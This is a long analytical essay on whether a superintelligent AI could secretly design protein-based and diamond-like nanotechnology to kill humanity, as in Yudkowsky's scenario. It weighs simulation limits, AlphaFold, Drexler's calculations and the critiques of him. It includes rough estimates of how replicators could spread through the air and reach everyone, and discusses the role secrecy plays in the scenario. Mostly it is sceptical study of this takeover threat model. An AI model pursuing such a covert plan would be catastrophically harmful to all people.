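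Simulations in nanotechnology research have already given conflicting results. Researchers simulated a germanium-tipped tool for placing pairs of carbon atoms on a diamond surface, and predicted that it would fail four times out of five. In a later, supposedly more advanced simulation, it succeeded every time. Experiments could have settled the matter, but the team that tried to work on diamond couldn't get clear enough images of its surface.

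The defenders' best reply is that an AI can choose what to build. It only has to find one workable design whose behaviour it can predict with confidence, not predict the behaviour of every molecule. Engineers do this when they make a bridge much stronger than their calculations require. The founder of a molecular nanotechnology company, who sides with titotal in a LessWrong discussion, partly agrees: if the moving parts are large, rigid and slow enough, they won't form or break chemical bonds by accident, and much simpler calculations will do. But the founder doesn't think this helps with making the parts, because that depends on the details of individual reactions. This approach also does little for the scenario's first stage, which uses proteins, because proteins are flexible and work in water.

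An AI might also discover better approximations. titotal says there is a hard mathematical limit to how accurate a calculation can be in a given time. That must be true, but nobody knows where the limit lies for the molecules that matter here, so we can't conclude from it that the task is impossible.

The founder's stronger objection is that an AI couldn't tell whether its new approximation was right. Chemists trust an approximation after comparing it with measurements on similar molecules, but there are hardly any measurements for diamond-like machine parts. The AI could compare its results with the literature, but some published results are wrong, and it might not know which ones.

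The Wright brothers' early gliders produced much less lift than the brothers had calculated, partly because they used a standard figure for air pressure that was about 50 per cent too high. They built a wind tunnel in 1901, tested up to 200 small wings and designed their next glider from their own data. A superintelligence might have done better, because Samuel Langley had already published a lower, more accurate figure. It could have noticed the conflict and designed a wing that would work with either value, although a quick test would still have been the surest way to find out which was right.

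### A game of pinball

Some things remain unpredictable even for someone who knows the laws of physics exactly and has unlimited computing power. In chaotic systems, small errors in measuring the starting state grow exponentially. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes the uncertainty as spreading leftwards through the digits of a number, from the tenths place to the tens.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, considers a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks of radius *R*, separated by gaps of length *L*. If the ball arrives a small distance *e* to one side of its expected path, the angle at which it hits the curved surface changes by at least *e*/*R*, and its new direction changes by twice as much. By the next disk, the error has grown to at least 2*L*/*R* times *e*. With disks of radius 2 centimetres and gaps of 5 centimetres, each bounce multiplies the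 error by at least five.

If you know the ball's position to within the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the error after 12 bounces is 5¹² times as large, or 2.4 centimetres, so you can't say whether the ball will hit the next disk. If you knew the position only to within a thousandth of a millimetre, the error would reach 1.6 centimetres after six bounces. Measuring 10,000 times more precisely therefore gains you only six more bounces. Quantum mechanics prevents you from gaining many more, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain.

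*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses the weather as its main everyday example of how chaos limits prediction. Beyond about ten days, detailed forecasts are less accurate than the historical average for the same place and time of year. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) applies this idea to stories in which an AI in a box says something that changes a person's tone of voice, setting off a chain of events that ends in nanofactories. No intelligence could predict such a chain. However, AI Impacts admits that few people's worries about AI depend on such stories.

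Yudkowsky's scenario doesn't depend on predicting chaotic systems. His AI orders proteins and pays someone to mix them, and if that person backs out, it can pay someone else. Several commenters on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* make the general point that people can plan around what they can't predict. People can't predict the weather a month ahead, but they build houses that can cope with whatever comes. Good pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it up a ramp. One commenter adds that a chaotic system is easy to steer, because a tiny push at the right moment can have a large effect later.

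These replies work well against a general claim that chaos would protect people. Cells are full of randomly moving molecules, and they copy themselves without predicting where each molecule will go. But steering a chaotic system requires constantly watching and correcting it, as the pinball player does. Another commenter on the same post notes that it stops doing what you wanted if you lose contact with it. So an AI can make up for poor predictions by observing results and adjusting, which in a laboratory means running experiments.

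### What AlphaFold needed

Protein folding is a good test of how far computation can replace experiment, because Yudkowsky chose the example himself. In his 2008 chapter, solving it is the AI's first major achievement, and in *That Alien Message*, a team of geniuses takes about a century to solve the alien senders' equivalent.

Predicting how a protein folds looks very hard in theory. If each link in a chain of 100 amino acids could take only three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Computer scientists have also proved that simplified versions of the problem are NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

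AlphaFold 2 got around these difficulties. In a blind contest in 2020, about two thirds of its predictions of protein structures were roughly as accurate as laboratory measurements. DeepMind had trained it in a few weeks on hardware equivalent to 100 to 200 graphics chips, so the critics who thought that even a superintelligence would need planet-sized computers were badly wrong. They had considered the worst cases, whereas evolution has favoured proteins that fold reliably. Exact quantum calculations need exponentially more computation as a system grows, but arguments based on this could fail in the same way, since a useful machine might also be an easy case.

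AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from data rather than working them out from physics. It was trained on about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that biologists had been filling since 1971, often with months or years of work on a single protein. It also compared each protein with its relatives in other species, because two amino acids that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded shape. AlphaFold was in effect using the results of a vast number of evolutionary experiments, many of which biologists had recorded. No such record exists for diamond-like machines, because nobody has made them.

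AlphaFold also arrived without a takeoff. DeepMind built it over about four years, it can do little besides predict molecular structures, and anyone has been able to download it since 2021. This is the sort of piecemeal progress Christiano expects.

The AI would also have to design new proteins. Researchers have improved quickly at one part of this, making a protein that sticks to a chosen target. In 2022, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington was testing tens of thousands of designs for each target, and well under 1 per cent of them worked. A year later, about 19 per cent of the designs from his group's program RFdiffusion worked across five targets. In 2024, DeepMind reported success rates of 9 to 88 per cent for its AlphaProteo system on seven targets, but the system failed completely on an eighth.

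These rates are impressive for a laboratory that can test 100 designs and keep the best, but much less so for an AI that needs a complicated machine to work the first time. The first nanosystem in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter resembles a ribosome, and the ribosome of *E. coli* has more than 50 different proteins. If a machine needs 50 new proteins and each has an independent 88 per cent chance of working, they will all work about once in 600 attempts. For an even chance, each protein would need a success rate of nearly 99 per cent. Sticking to a target is also much simpler than assembling other molecules in order.

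An AI could improve its chances by ordering several versions of each part, using a simpler design, or paying a laboratory to test the parts separately, as human designers do. Success rates may well keep rising, partly because each round of tests gives the next program more data to learn from. This makes it more plausible that an AI could eventually design such a machine, but the progress so far has come from extensive testing.

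### Proofs and enzymes

AI's record in 2026 is strongest where it can check its own answers without a laboratory. The most striking case is reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026). Many of the papers come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so an AI can try thousands of approaches and discard the failures within minutes. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

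Biology has been less clear-cut. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, September 2026). The New York Times then asked how much of the discovery was Claude's (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026). A group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

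If the group is right, Claude was working from several years of other people's research. Its contribution would still have some value. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to be good at seeing what others have missed in existing data, and one disputed case is little evidence of what a much more capable AI could do. But the case is also weak evidence that an AI can do without the laboratory, and the mathematical results, however good, are hardly evidence of that at all.

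### How much insight, computation and experiment?

The most useful exchange on this question took place in 2023, under a post in which titotal argued that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research. A commenter replied that what mattered was whether a million superintelligences could build one within a few years, not the current rate.

The commenter put the chance that a general-purpose nanofactory is possible at 80 per cent if it must be made of diamond-like material, and 95 per cent if any material would do. If one is possible, a galaxy full of superintelligences could surely build it in a million years, so the commenter then asked how much insight, computation and experiment the job needs, and whether a million superintelligences could supply enough. The commenter thought that insight would be easy to supply and that either computation or experimental data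 would be the main constraint. The final guess was about 50 per cent that they could build some very powerful nanofactory, and only 5 per cent that they could build a diamond-like one.

titotal agreed about the galaxy, and was more than 95 per cent confident that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria is possible, without knowing how much more impressive. For diamond-like nanofactories, titotal's figure was somewhere between 0 and 10 per cent. Even with a million superintelligences working together, titotal guessed that they wouldn't succeed within a few years, because they would run short of experiments. People in laboratories work at human speed, and an automated laboratory would take time to build. A nanofactory could run experiments much faster, but the AI wouldn't have one yet.

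Their numbers are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. The commenter admitted that the 50 per cent was made up, but the reasoning behind it is easier to assess. The commenter argued that nobody knows how much research the job needs, even to within many powers of ten, and that superintelligences could do many powers of ten more research than people have done. If the job needs between one and a trillion (10¹²) times as much research as people have done, with each power of ten equally likely, then superintelligences that could do a million times as much would have a 50 per cent chance of success.

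This works only if they can multiply the scarcest input. If that is experiments, and they could run only ten times as many as people have, their chance under the same assumptions would be about 8 per cent. They could raise it by learning more from each experiment, as in *That Alien Message*. If they learned 1,000 times as much from each one, the chance would be 33 per cent.

The discussion with the company founder was less productive. Another participant imagined 10,000 of the best human engineers, with perfect memories, thinking for a billion years. They could use 10³⁰ computer operations in total but run no interesting experiments. The participant gave them perhaps a 40 per cent chance of designing working nanotechnology. The founder gave them no chance, and compared their task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back.

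That comparison doesn't quite fit, because the engineers know the physical laws that determine how molecules react, while no physical law determines how many fingers a stranger will hold up. It works better for facts about a particular laboratory, such as whether a technician has contaminated the samples. An AI that sends its instructions by email couldn't deduce such facts, so it would have to ask someone or design something that worked anyway.

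In an earlier post, titotal also went through Yudkowsky's plan step by step, asking whether an AI could get each step right within the first few tries, with almost no experiments. titotal thought it could easily persuade the laboratories, but probably couldn't design a working nanofactory out of proteins or a weapon that killed everyone. titotal put the chance that at least one step would fail this test at more than 99 per cent. That seems too confident for what titotal described as guesses and impressions, especially after AlphaFold. The estimate also assumes almost no testing, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to do some.

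More testing takes more time and gives people more chances to notice. The commenter who gave nanofactories a 50 per cent chance wasn't assuming the AI would build them secretly, and thought secrecy would probably make the job significantly harder. Yudkowsky's scenario needs secrecy, so even someone who accepts the 50 per cent figure should give this step a lower chance.

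## Does physics allow diamond-like machines that outperform living cells?

Living cells show that microscopic machines can copy themselves using sunlight, air and a few minerals. The scenario's replicators are supposed to be better than cells, with stiff, strongly bonded parts that no organism makes. Eric Drexler's calculations suggest that machines with such parts are possible, but they may still be worse than cells. Even one that beats cells at some job inside a sealed factory may not survive outdoors. Much of the debate addresses two different questions, because defenders argue that a rigid machine could work somewhere, while critics argue that it would lose to bacteria.

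### Drexler's calculations

In 1981, Drexler proposed designing proteins and using them to build machinery that positions reactive molecules with atomic precision. He later turned to stiffer materials in his doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), and in *Nanosystems* (1992). *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) reproduces the book's opening claims that machines could place reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, less than the 0.154 nanometres between neighbouring atoms in diamond, and that each device could perform more than a million operations a second. The book also claims that a factory could make a kilogram of product in under 10,000 seconds (a little less than three hours) and double its own productive equipment in the same time.

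A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. One arm placing a million atoms a second would need more than a trillion years to place them all, so a factory would need about 5 × 10¹⁵ arms to do it in about three hours. An arm in Drexler's design has only about 4 million atoms, so all those arms together would weigh less than half a gram. The factory's extraordinary productivity comes from each arm placing its own weight in atoms every four seconds, although the arms would be a small part of a factory that also had to purify its materials, power its machinery and get rid of heat.

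The speed isn't absurd by the standards of chemistry. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote Drexler's comparison with carbonic anhydrase, an enzyme that can process almost a million molecules a second. But that enzyme repeats one simple reaction. The ribosome, which follows instructions as Drexler's arm would, adds only about 20 amino acids a second in *E. coli*.

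The arm also has to hit its target, and everything at room temperature shakes. If a part behaves like a spring of stiffness *s*, heat typically displaces it by √(*kT*/*s*), where *kT* is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The displacements follow a bell curve, so we can work out how often the tip of an arm would be more than 0.1 nanometres off in a given direction:

| Stiffness (newtons per metre) | Typical displacement (nanometres) | Chance of being more than 0.1 nanometres off |
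|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 62% |
| 1 | 0.064 | 12% |
| 10 | 0.020 | about 1 in a million |
| 20 | 0.014 | about 4 in a trillion |

Drexler wants diamond because it is stiff, and a stiffer arm places atoms more accurately. At a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre, the arm's usual error is larger than a carbon bond, and it would put atoms in the wrong place most of the time. At 10, the usual error is about an eighth of a bond. Doubling the stiffness to 20 makes large errors hundreds of thousands of times rarer. A single carbon–carbon bond has a stretching stiffness of about 440 newtons per metre, so a short, thick arm of diamond-like material should reach 10 or 20.

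Such small error rates matter because the product has so many parts. If an arm made a copy of itself from 4 million atoms and misplaced one in a million, the average copy would have four mistakes and fewer than 2 per cent of copies would have none. At four in a trillion, only about one copy in 70,000 would have a mistake. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of the American nanotechnology programme, similarly notes that when molecules assemble themselves, the chance of a critical error rises with the number of parts until almost nothing works. Factories reduce this problem by testing parts before combining them, and a molecular factory could do the same.

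So the common objection that heat would shake a molecular machine out of alignment fails if the design is stiff enough. *Nanosystems* has one chapter on positional uncertainty and another on errors and damage. The formula doesn't show whether the chemistry would work or how anyone would make the first arm.

### Smalley's fingers and Jones's soft machines

The best-known criticism of Drexler came from Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel prize for discovering buckminsterfullerene, a molecule of 60 carbon atoms. According to Rintamaki, Drexler's popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) had introduced the idea of grey goo, which was alarming the public by 2000. In *Scientific American* in 2001, Smalley argued that Drexler's assemblers were impossible for two reasons. First, controlling a reaction would mean controlling about ten atoms around it, and there was no room for that many "fat fingers".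 Second, the fingers would be sticky, because an atom that bonded to the manipulator might not come off.

Drexler replied that the reactions he had in mind needed control of about three atoms rather than ten, and that experimenters had already placed single atoms. Rintamaki thinks Drexler won the debate, and some of Drexler's defenders believe that Smalley never read *Nanosystems*. Drexler seems to have the stronger argument on fat fingers. A chemist doesn't hold every atom in a reaction, and an arm doesn't have to either if it can bring a reactive molecule to one site and keep it away from the others. The sticky fingers problem is more serious, but it depends on the molecules involved. The tool has to hold its cargo more weakly than the product does, which may be true of some tools but not others.

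Smalley had a better argument in their last exchange, in 2003. He thought that controlling a reaction requires "something very much like an enzyme". Enzymes work in water, and chemistry in water can't make materials such as silicon or steel. So an assembler either uses enzymes and makes roughly what living things make, or works without water and needs a kind of chemistry nobody has demonstrated. Drexler chose the second option and argued that mechanical positioning would replace enzymes. The National Research Council, which did not treat Smalley's objections as decisive, concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems could become, and called for experiments.

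The physicist Richard Jones objected for a different reason. He accepts that biology is "an existence proof for radical nanotechnology", but in *NanoDebate* (2005) he denies that it proves Drexler's version possible, because the machines in cells aren't mechanical in the engineer's sense. They have floppy parts and work in water, where molecules constantly knock them about. For example, the protein kinesin carries cargo through the cell on two feet. Random jostling, which Drexler's stiff arm has to resist, swings one foot forward, and chemical fuel keeps it from slipping back.

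Jones's argument weakens a common reply to sceptics. In an online debate (*Nanotechnology debate round 1 to Merkle over Moskovits*), Merkle points out that ribosomes build large structures from molecular parts. That is a good answer to the claim that molecular assemblers must be hopelessly inefficient. But ribosomes are soft and wet, so they aren't evidence for or against the possibility of a hard, dry assembler.

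Since then, engineers have mostly taken Jones's approach. The online notebook *Nanotechnology* (1995) notes in a July 2026 update that even people inspired by Drexler have ended up pursuing wetter, more chemical technology than he first imagined. This may show only that proteins and DNA were easier starting points. The notebook's writer, who once believed in Drexler's vision, doesn't think the reason is that people were too stupid or conservative to see its merits.

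### bhauth's objections and Kwa's replies

In 2023, bhauth posted a much more detailed version of the chemical objections on LessWrong, arguing against any self-replicating microscopic machine that works in a fundamentally different way from life and is superior because of it. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher who says he is no expert in chemistry, wrote the most popular reply. He complained that bhauth had barely engaged with *Nanosystems* and that several of the objections, such as those to molten material and metal parts, had nothing to do with Drexler's designs. Four other objections do concern those designs.

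bhauth argues that a replicator needs water inside it. Surfaces attract each other, and this attraction becomes relatively stronger as objects get smaller. In a cell, water surrounds every part and largely cancels the attraction. In a dry machine, bhauth expects loose parts to clump together and movable arms to stick to the walls.

Kwa replied that parts can't clump if strong bonds fix them in place. A machine also needs parts that move, but designers of dry machines have an answer for those too. Freitas and Merkle note that designers have studied sticking since 1959, when the physicist Richard Feynman suggested running tiny bearings dry, and that Drexler analysed how symmetry could prevent it. Two surfaces can attract each other strongly and still slide if the attraction hardly changes as they move. Suppose a ring with nine evenly spaced bumps turns inside a ring with 14. Because 9 and 14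 have no common factor, the pattern of contacts repeats 126 times per turn, and the small pushes and pulls nearly cancel out. So sticking limits which shapes a designer can use, and it would be a bigger problem for an irregular part that came loose.

Without water, the machine needs a vacuum or a very pure gas, because the unfinished surface of a diamond reacts with almost anything. bhauth thinks that gas would inevitably leak in whenever the machine took in raw materials, and that pumping it out would take too much energy. Kwa answered that *Nanosystems* describes a pump and that the work required is small. He is right about the work. Emptying a cubic micrometre, about the volume of a bacterium, against atmospheric pressure takes at least 10⁻¹³ joules. Building a bacterium of that size takes 40,000 times as much energy, assuming one kilocalorie per gram, which is roughly the scale of what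 cells use.

Leaks are harder to dismiss. A carbon machine weighing a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, would contain 50 billion atoms. If one stray oxygen molecule got in with every million atoms of raw material, the machine would take in 50,000 of them while making one copy of itself, and each could ruin a tool or a surface before the pump removed it. A very selective entrance and several airlocks in a row might reduce the number to almost nothing. Neither bhauth nor Kwa estimated a leak rate, so their exchange doesn't settle whether a machine the size of a bacterium has room for enough airlocks.

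bhauth's third objection is that catalysts have to flex. An enzyme closes around the molecules it works on and changes shape as they react, which lets cells use a reaction that releases energy to drive one that needs it. bhauth argues that a rigid arm couldn't do this and couldn't tell whether a reaction had happened. A tool flexible enough for the job would shake so much that the arm couldn't aim it.

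Kwa replied that an arm that puts each molecule in the right place doesn't need a catalyst to select the molecule, and that *Nanosystems* gives several ways around the problem. The book also has a section on measuring shape and position by touch, so an arm might be able to feel whether it had added an atom. An organic chemist who wrote to titotal about enzymes raised another difficulty for bhauth. Chemists already use small catalysts that are held together entirely by strong bonds and work without changing shape much. Making one stiffer can make it more active, provided the stiff parts don't get in the way of the molecules it binds. But stiffness limits the possible designs, and the chemist thought it was often better to leave a catalyst some flexibility.

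The last objection is that it is hard to see how a machine with a diamond shell could grow and divide, because bhauth knows of nothing that can remove carbon atoms from diamond in a controlled way at low temperature. Kwa suggested a shell made of panels. The machine would build a second set of panels inside itself, join it to the first and unfold the combined set into two shells. bhauth answered that the joints wouldn't be airtight, so the earlier argument about leaks would apply again. It seems a mistake to assume that a machine must divide as bacteria do, since a factory can build another factory next door. But that still requires creating a vacuum for the second factory and closing its walls around it.

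bhauth also has a broader argument that doesn't depend on diamond. Suppose engineers did manage to put tiny mechanical arms in a cell. The cell would still need enzymes to obtain energy and prepare its materials, and ribosomes to make the enzymes. The arms would then be useful only for building more arms. One commenter proposed an arm that walks over its product one block at a time and keeps track of its position by counting steps, so that it doesn't need to be stiff. bhauth replied that cells already build their internal scaffolding in a rather similar way, and that instructions for every movement would take more information than the code for a protein.

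This is a good reason to doubt that adding machinery to a cell would make it reproduce faster. It is a weaker objection if the arms make something that cells can't, such as a fast computer, because people would accept slower reproduction to get it. Kwa points out that Drexler designed his system for manufacturing and computing, not for copying itself in the wild, and allows that it might use more energy than life does or work only in certain environments. He still thinks bhauth's objections don't rule out people building a diamond-like replicator in under 500 years, given good research practices and perhaps some narrow AI tools. Even so, the problem could be too hard for an AI to solve quickly and in secret.

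### Friction and a shaking workpiece

Muireall Prase, a critic on the EA Forum, engages with *Nanosystems* more directly than bhauth does, comparing the book's figures with thirty years of later simulations and measurements. Some of the best bearings studied, made of nested carbon nanotubes, seem to have friction orders of magnitude higher than Drexler's figures. Jones likewise thinks *Nanosystems* substantially underestimates friction at this scale.

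The evidence is very uncertain. Cook, Buehler and Spakovszky (2012) report that published estimates of friction in nanotube bearings differ by as much as eight orders of magnitude. Hall (2000), in *Low-Friction Nanoscale Linear Bearings*, reported that real nested nanotubes can slide with little friction. *Evaluating the Friction of Rotary Joints in Molecular Machines* (2017) compared simulations of two bearings of similar size at room temperature: a pair of nested nanotubes and a hypothetical joint that turns around single chemical bonds in a diamond-like housing. The nanotubes had 120 times as much friction.

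The simulated joint has a drag coefficient of 2 × 10⁻³⁵ kg m² per second, and it wastes power equal to this coefficient times the square of its speed in radians per second. Suppose a factory's machinery has one such joint in every 100 cubic nanometres, all turning a billion times a second, about the speed Drexler has in mind. Each cubic centimetre would give off about 8 kilowatts. With nanotube bearings, which would have 120 times the drag, it would give off about 950 kilowatts, far more than the 100 or so that Drexler thought a cooling system could remove.

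But friction like this would slow the factory down without making it impossible. If the nanotube bearings turned at a tenth of the speed, they would give off a hundredth of the heat, or 9.5 kilowatts. A factory ten times slower than Drexler's would still be remarkable, but less so compared with bacteria, and the claim that artificial replicators would outgrow living ones depends on speed.

Prase also thinks that Drexler mostly analyses isolated parts and the places where they meet, and that everything looks much worse when the whole assembly moves. A stiff arm doesn't help much if the object it is working on wobbles. If the arm has a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre and the product's mount has a stiffness of 1, they behave like two springs in a row, with a combined stiffness of only 0.9. The chance of missing by more than 0.1 nanometres then rises from one in a million to about one in seven.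 A long product would be worse still, because a tiny rotation at one end becomes a large movement at the other.

Drexler's factory partly avoids this by keeping the first products small. In the system Freitas and Merkle describe, molecular assemblers make small blocks, other machines join those into larger blocks, and so on. If each stage combined a thousand pieces, ten stages would get from molecules to a car. Only the first stages have to place single molecules, and they work on objects small enough to hold firmly. But the mounts and arms still have to be stiff all the way down to a common base, and Prase objects that nobody has shown this for a complete machine.

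The behavior of complete machines is also uncertain. Moving parts lose energy by sending sound waves through the structure. At this scale, bending almost any material also produces electric charges, which can make it much stiffer or softer than the usual formulas predict. Some of these effects might help the designer. But like reactions, they are hard to simulate accurately, and experiments on such small parts are difficult to set up.

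Even so, Prase wouldn't be surprised if machines could be a hundred times more productive than living things at making the same kinds of products. Prase thinks it would be much harder to build a system that could make almost anything, or to improve speed and energy efficiency further. This is a large concession from a critic, because a hundredfold advantage in a factory would be enough to transform several industries. But machines with that advantage might or might not be able to get their own energy and materials outdoors.

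### Why has evolution not made diamond?

Yudkowsky argues that evolution could have missed these machines even if they work. Evolution improves organisms by small mutations, each of which has to be useful or at least harmless, so it can't reach a design that needs several new parts at once. A wheel and its bearing, for example, are useless without each other. He says that biology has invented freely rotating wheels in only three known cases, including the motor that turns a bacterium's tail and the enzyme ATP synthase, although an engineer would have little trouble designing one.

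Yudkowsky thinks strong bonds present the same difficulty. A small change to a weakly bonded protein often gives another protein that folds and does something similar, but a small change to a strongly bonded structure is more likely to give something useless. Evolution therefore explores weakly bonded designs, while an engineer can change many things at once and jump to a strongly bonded one. For general audiences, he has repeatedly said that "static cling" holds proteins together, in contrast to the strong bonds of diamond.

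titotal objected in 2023 that this is false. Covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, run along the whole length of a protein's chain. These bonds typically have strengths of hundreds of kilojoules per mole. The chain then folds into a shape that weaker interactions help to hold, including hydrogen bonds at around 10 kilojoules per mole and van der Waals forces, the nearest thing to static cling, at 4 or less. Some proteins also have covalent links between different parts of the folded chain. titotal thought it especially misleading to call nanomachines "covalently bonded" alternatives to biology, since biology is full of covalent bonds.

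Yudkowsky answered that he had never meant to deny this. He argued that a structure fails at its weakest point, so a frame of steel beams joined with sticky tape is only as strong as the tape. He wanted people to see a physical reason why flesh is weaker than diamond, so that they wouldn't think living things have to be weak. He conceded that the comparison fails for bone, whose bonds are individually about as strong as those in diamond. He attributed bone's weakness mainly to its irregular structure and fault lines.

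titotal revised the post as well. An organic chemist had written to say that counting bonds was a poor measure, because many weak bonds in a row can hold more than one strong bond, as they do between the fibres of Kevlar. In water, the chemist added, most proteins keep their shape through hydrogen bonds and their tendency to hide their oily parts. titotal included these comments and rewrote a summary that had put too much weight on covalent bonds. titotal also accepts that diamond-like machines could be physically stronger than biology, and doesn't expect evolution to have found the best molecular machinery possible.

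So titotal was right that several of Yudkowsky's statements were false as worded, and Yudkowsky was right that weak interactions largely determine a protein's shape and explain why heat destroys it. But this dispute could not settle whether a diamond-like replicator would work. Weak bonds are often useful. An enzyme can bind a molecule and then release it because the binding is weak. A cell can also cut a broken protein into amino acids and reuse them, while a broken diamond part is much harder to recycle.

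The argument about evolution matters more, and the best reply to it is bhauth's *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, which argues that organisms don't make diamond because the chemistry is unsuited to enzymes. Organisms make bone from calcium phosphate, whose ions dissolve in water and are easy for proteins to carry. To grow diamond, something has to attach a fourth neighbour to a carbon atom that already has three, which requires intermediates too reactive for enzymes to stabilise. A reader who had thought enzymes could do this came to agree that it would be very hard, though he could still imagine a few routes.

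bhauth also disputes the example of the wheel. Proteins that unwind DNA rotate, and so do several others. In bhauth's view, rotation is rare because a protein that rocks back and forth is usually smaller and just as good, while evolution seems quite able to produce rotating machines where they help.

This weakens the claim that diamond is an easy target that evolution happened to miss, but it doesn't show that evolution finds every useful design. One LessWrong commenter gives the example of the genetic code, in which three DNA letters specify each amino acid. A code with four letters per amino acid would allow 256 combinations instead of 64, and ordinary viruses couldn't use the cell's machinery. Evolution is very unlikely to make this switch, because every gene would have to change at once. A simple program can rewrite the sequence, though making a cell that could read it would be far more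 work. The resulting organism would still be a soft, wet cell, so Yudkowsky's argument supports redesigned life at least as well as it supports diamond machines.

It is also unclear how much strength would matter. *Nanosystems* describes large components with a tensile strength of about 50 gigapascals. bhauth cites tests in which real diamond films, a quarter of a millimetre thick, broke at 0.23 to 0.41 gigapascals. Flaws weaken large crystals, and a commenter on bhauth's post reasonably replied that machinery working atom by atom could avoid them. But a replicator doesn't need to be strong to be dangerous. Soft-bodied parasites get through human skin, and another commenter noted that a machine that eats a forest doesn't need a diamond trunk to reach the light, since the trees that would have shaded it are gone.

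### Sunlight, air and competitors

Jacob Cannell, who argued that the brain is near the limits of efficient computing, also thinks that cells are close to the best possible microscopic robots, and that nanotechnology therefore couldn't beat them by much. Work by the physicist Jeremy England gives this some support. England calculated the least heat a self-copying system must give off, given how fast it grows, how ordered it is and how long it lasts. *E. coli* gives off less than six times that minimum.

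A factor of six leaves little room to reduce the heat from copying, but that heat isn't usually what stops microbes from growing outdoors. They run short of light or of some nutrient, often iron. Most plants store only about 1 per cent of the sunlight that falls on them, whereas ordinary solar panels turn more than 20 per cent of it into electricity. A replicator that collected light as well as a solar panel and needed no iron could have a large advantage over algae, even if it copied itself no more efficiently than a bacterium. bhauth claims to have designed a way for cells to take carbon from the air more efficiently than plants do. If so, evolution has missed an improvement in one of the most important reactions on Earth.

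Making diamond doesn't take an impossible amount of energy either. Turning the carbon in carbon dioxide into diamond takes at least 400 kilojoules per mole, somewhat less than turning it into sugar. At perfect efficiency, a replicator with a trillionth of a gram of carbon and one square micrometre of surface facing the midday sun would collect enough energy to make a copy in about half a minute. At 1 per cent efficiency, it would need just under an hour, or several hours when averaged over day and night. The one-hour doubling time that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Drexler is therefore optimistic, but the supply of sunlight doesn't rule it out.

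Diamond-like machines would face other problems outdoors. One LessWrong defender of *Nanosystems* believes that Drexler's physics is mostly right, and that machines could perform most chemical reactions with 99 per cent efficiency and copy themselves in an hour. These machines would run on electricity, trace metals and ultrapure gases. Air contains water, oxygen, dust and spores, and a replicator the size of a bacterium would have to carry equipment to filter them all out. Ultraviolet light breaks chemical bonds, and a solar-powered machine can't avoid sunlight. In the doom scenario, the machines then have to enter people's bodies and keep working there. Physics World's *Friction at the nano-scale* (2005) doubted that nanoscale structures could be mechanically and chemically tough enough for that.

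No one has designed a complete machine that could do all this, so nobody can calculate how quickly it would reproduce. The calculations in *Nanosystems* support a system that works indoors on prepared materials. Defenders of a replicator that beats algae have to assume that a superintelligence could fit purification, repair and protection into the same tiny space without losing the speed advantage. bhauth has to assume that it couldn't, and that no unfamiliar design would do better. bhauth's objections make the defenders' assumption look doubtful, but they are based on known chemistry and can't cover every possible machine.

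To reach everyone, the replicators in this scenario only have to become common enough in the air; they don't have to outcompete life. A person breathes about ten cubic metres of air a day. One machine in every ten cubic metres of the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere would mean about 5 × 10¹⁶ machines, weighing 50 kilograms in all. A single machine would reach that number in 56 doublings, which would take a little over two days at one doubling an hour.

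Slower machines would have to multiply faster than rain removed them, and rain washes particles of this size out of the air after about a week. A population that doubled every day and lost a seventh of its members each day would still reach that number in about ten weeks. If it doubled more slowly than about every five days, the population in the air would shrink, unless the machines could also grow on the ground or in the sea. So a replicator much worse than algae might be good enough, but it would have to survive outdoors for weeks without anyone noticing. Fast growth could also be noticed. According to Rintamaki, Freitas argued that replicators consuming the biosphere would be easy to detect because of the heat they gave off.

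titotal draws a practical conclusion from life's head start of more than three billion years. Anyone who wanted effective replicators quickly, whether a person or an AI short of godlike, would do better to modify what biology already offers than to start again with diamond. Yudkowsky's plan starts with biology too, since its first machines are proteins. He needs a second step, in which those proteins build something harder, and bhauth's argument about reactive intermediates applies most directly there. A protein that could assemble diamond would have to handle chemicals that destroy proteins.

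## How far has laboratory work on molecular assembly got?

Another possible route to diamond machinery skips proteins and starts with a microscope that can move single atoms. A small group of researchers chose this route in 2000. In 2023, titotal reviewed their publications and concluded that the research was "fairly dead". Since then, a company in Ottawa has reported experiments that achieve part of the group's aim, though on silicon rather than diamond.

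### The Nanofactory Collaboration

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration informally while they were at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company. They wanted to build a desktop factory that would turn a simple fuel such as natural gas into diamond-like products, including computers and medical robots. By 2010 the collaboration had 25 participants at 13 institutions in four countries, according to its *What is a Nanofactory?*.

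titotal describes a plan in four stages. The group would first make mechanosynthesis work on diamond, then use it to assemble complex structures under computer control. Next, it would find a way to run a huge number of assembly operations at once. Finally, it would build a nanofactory that could make many things, including a copy of itself. The group expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

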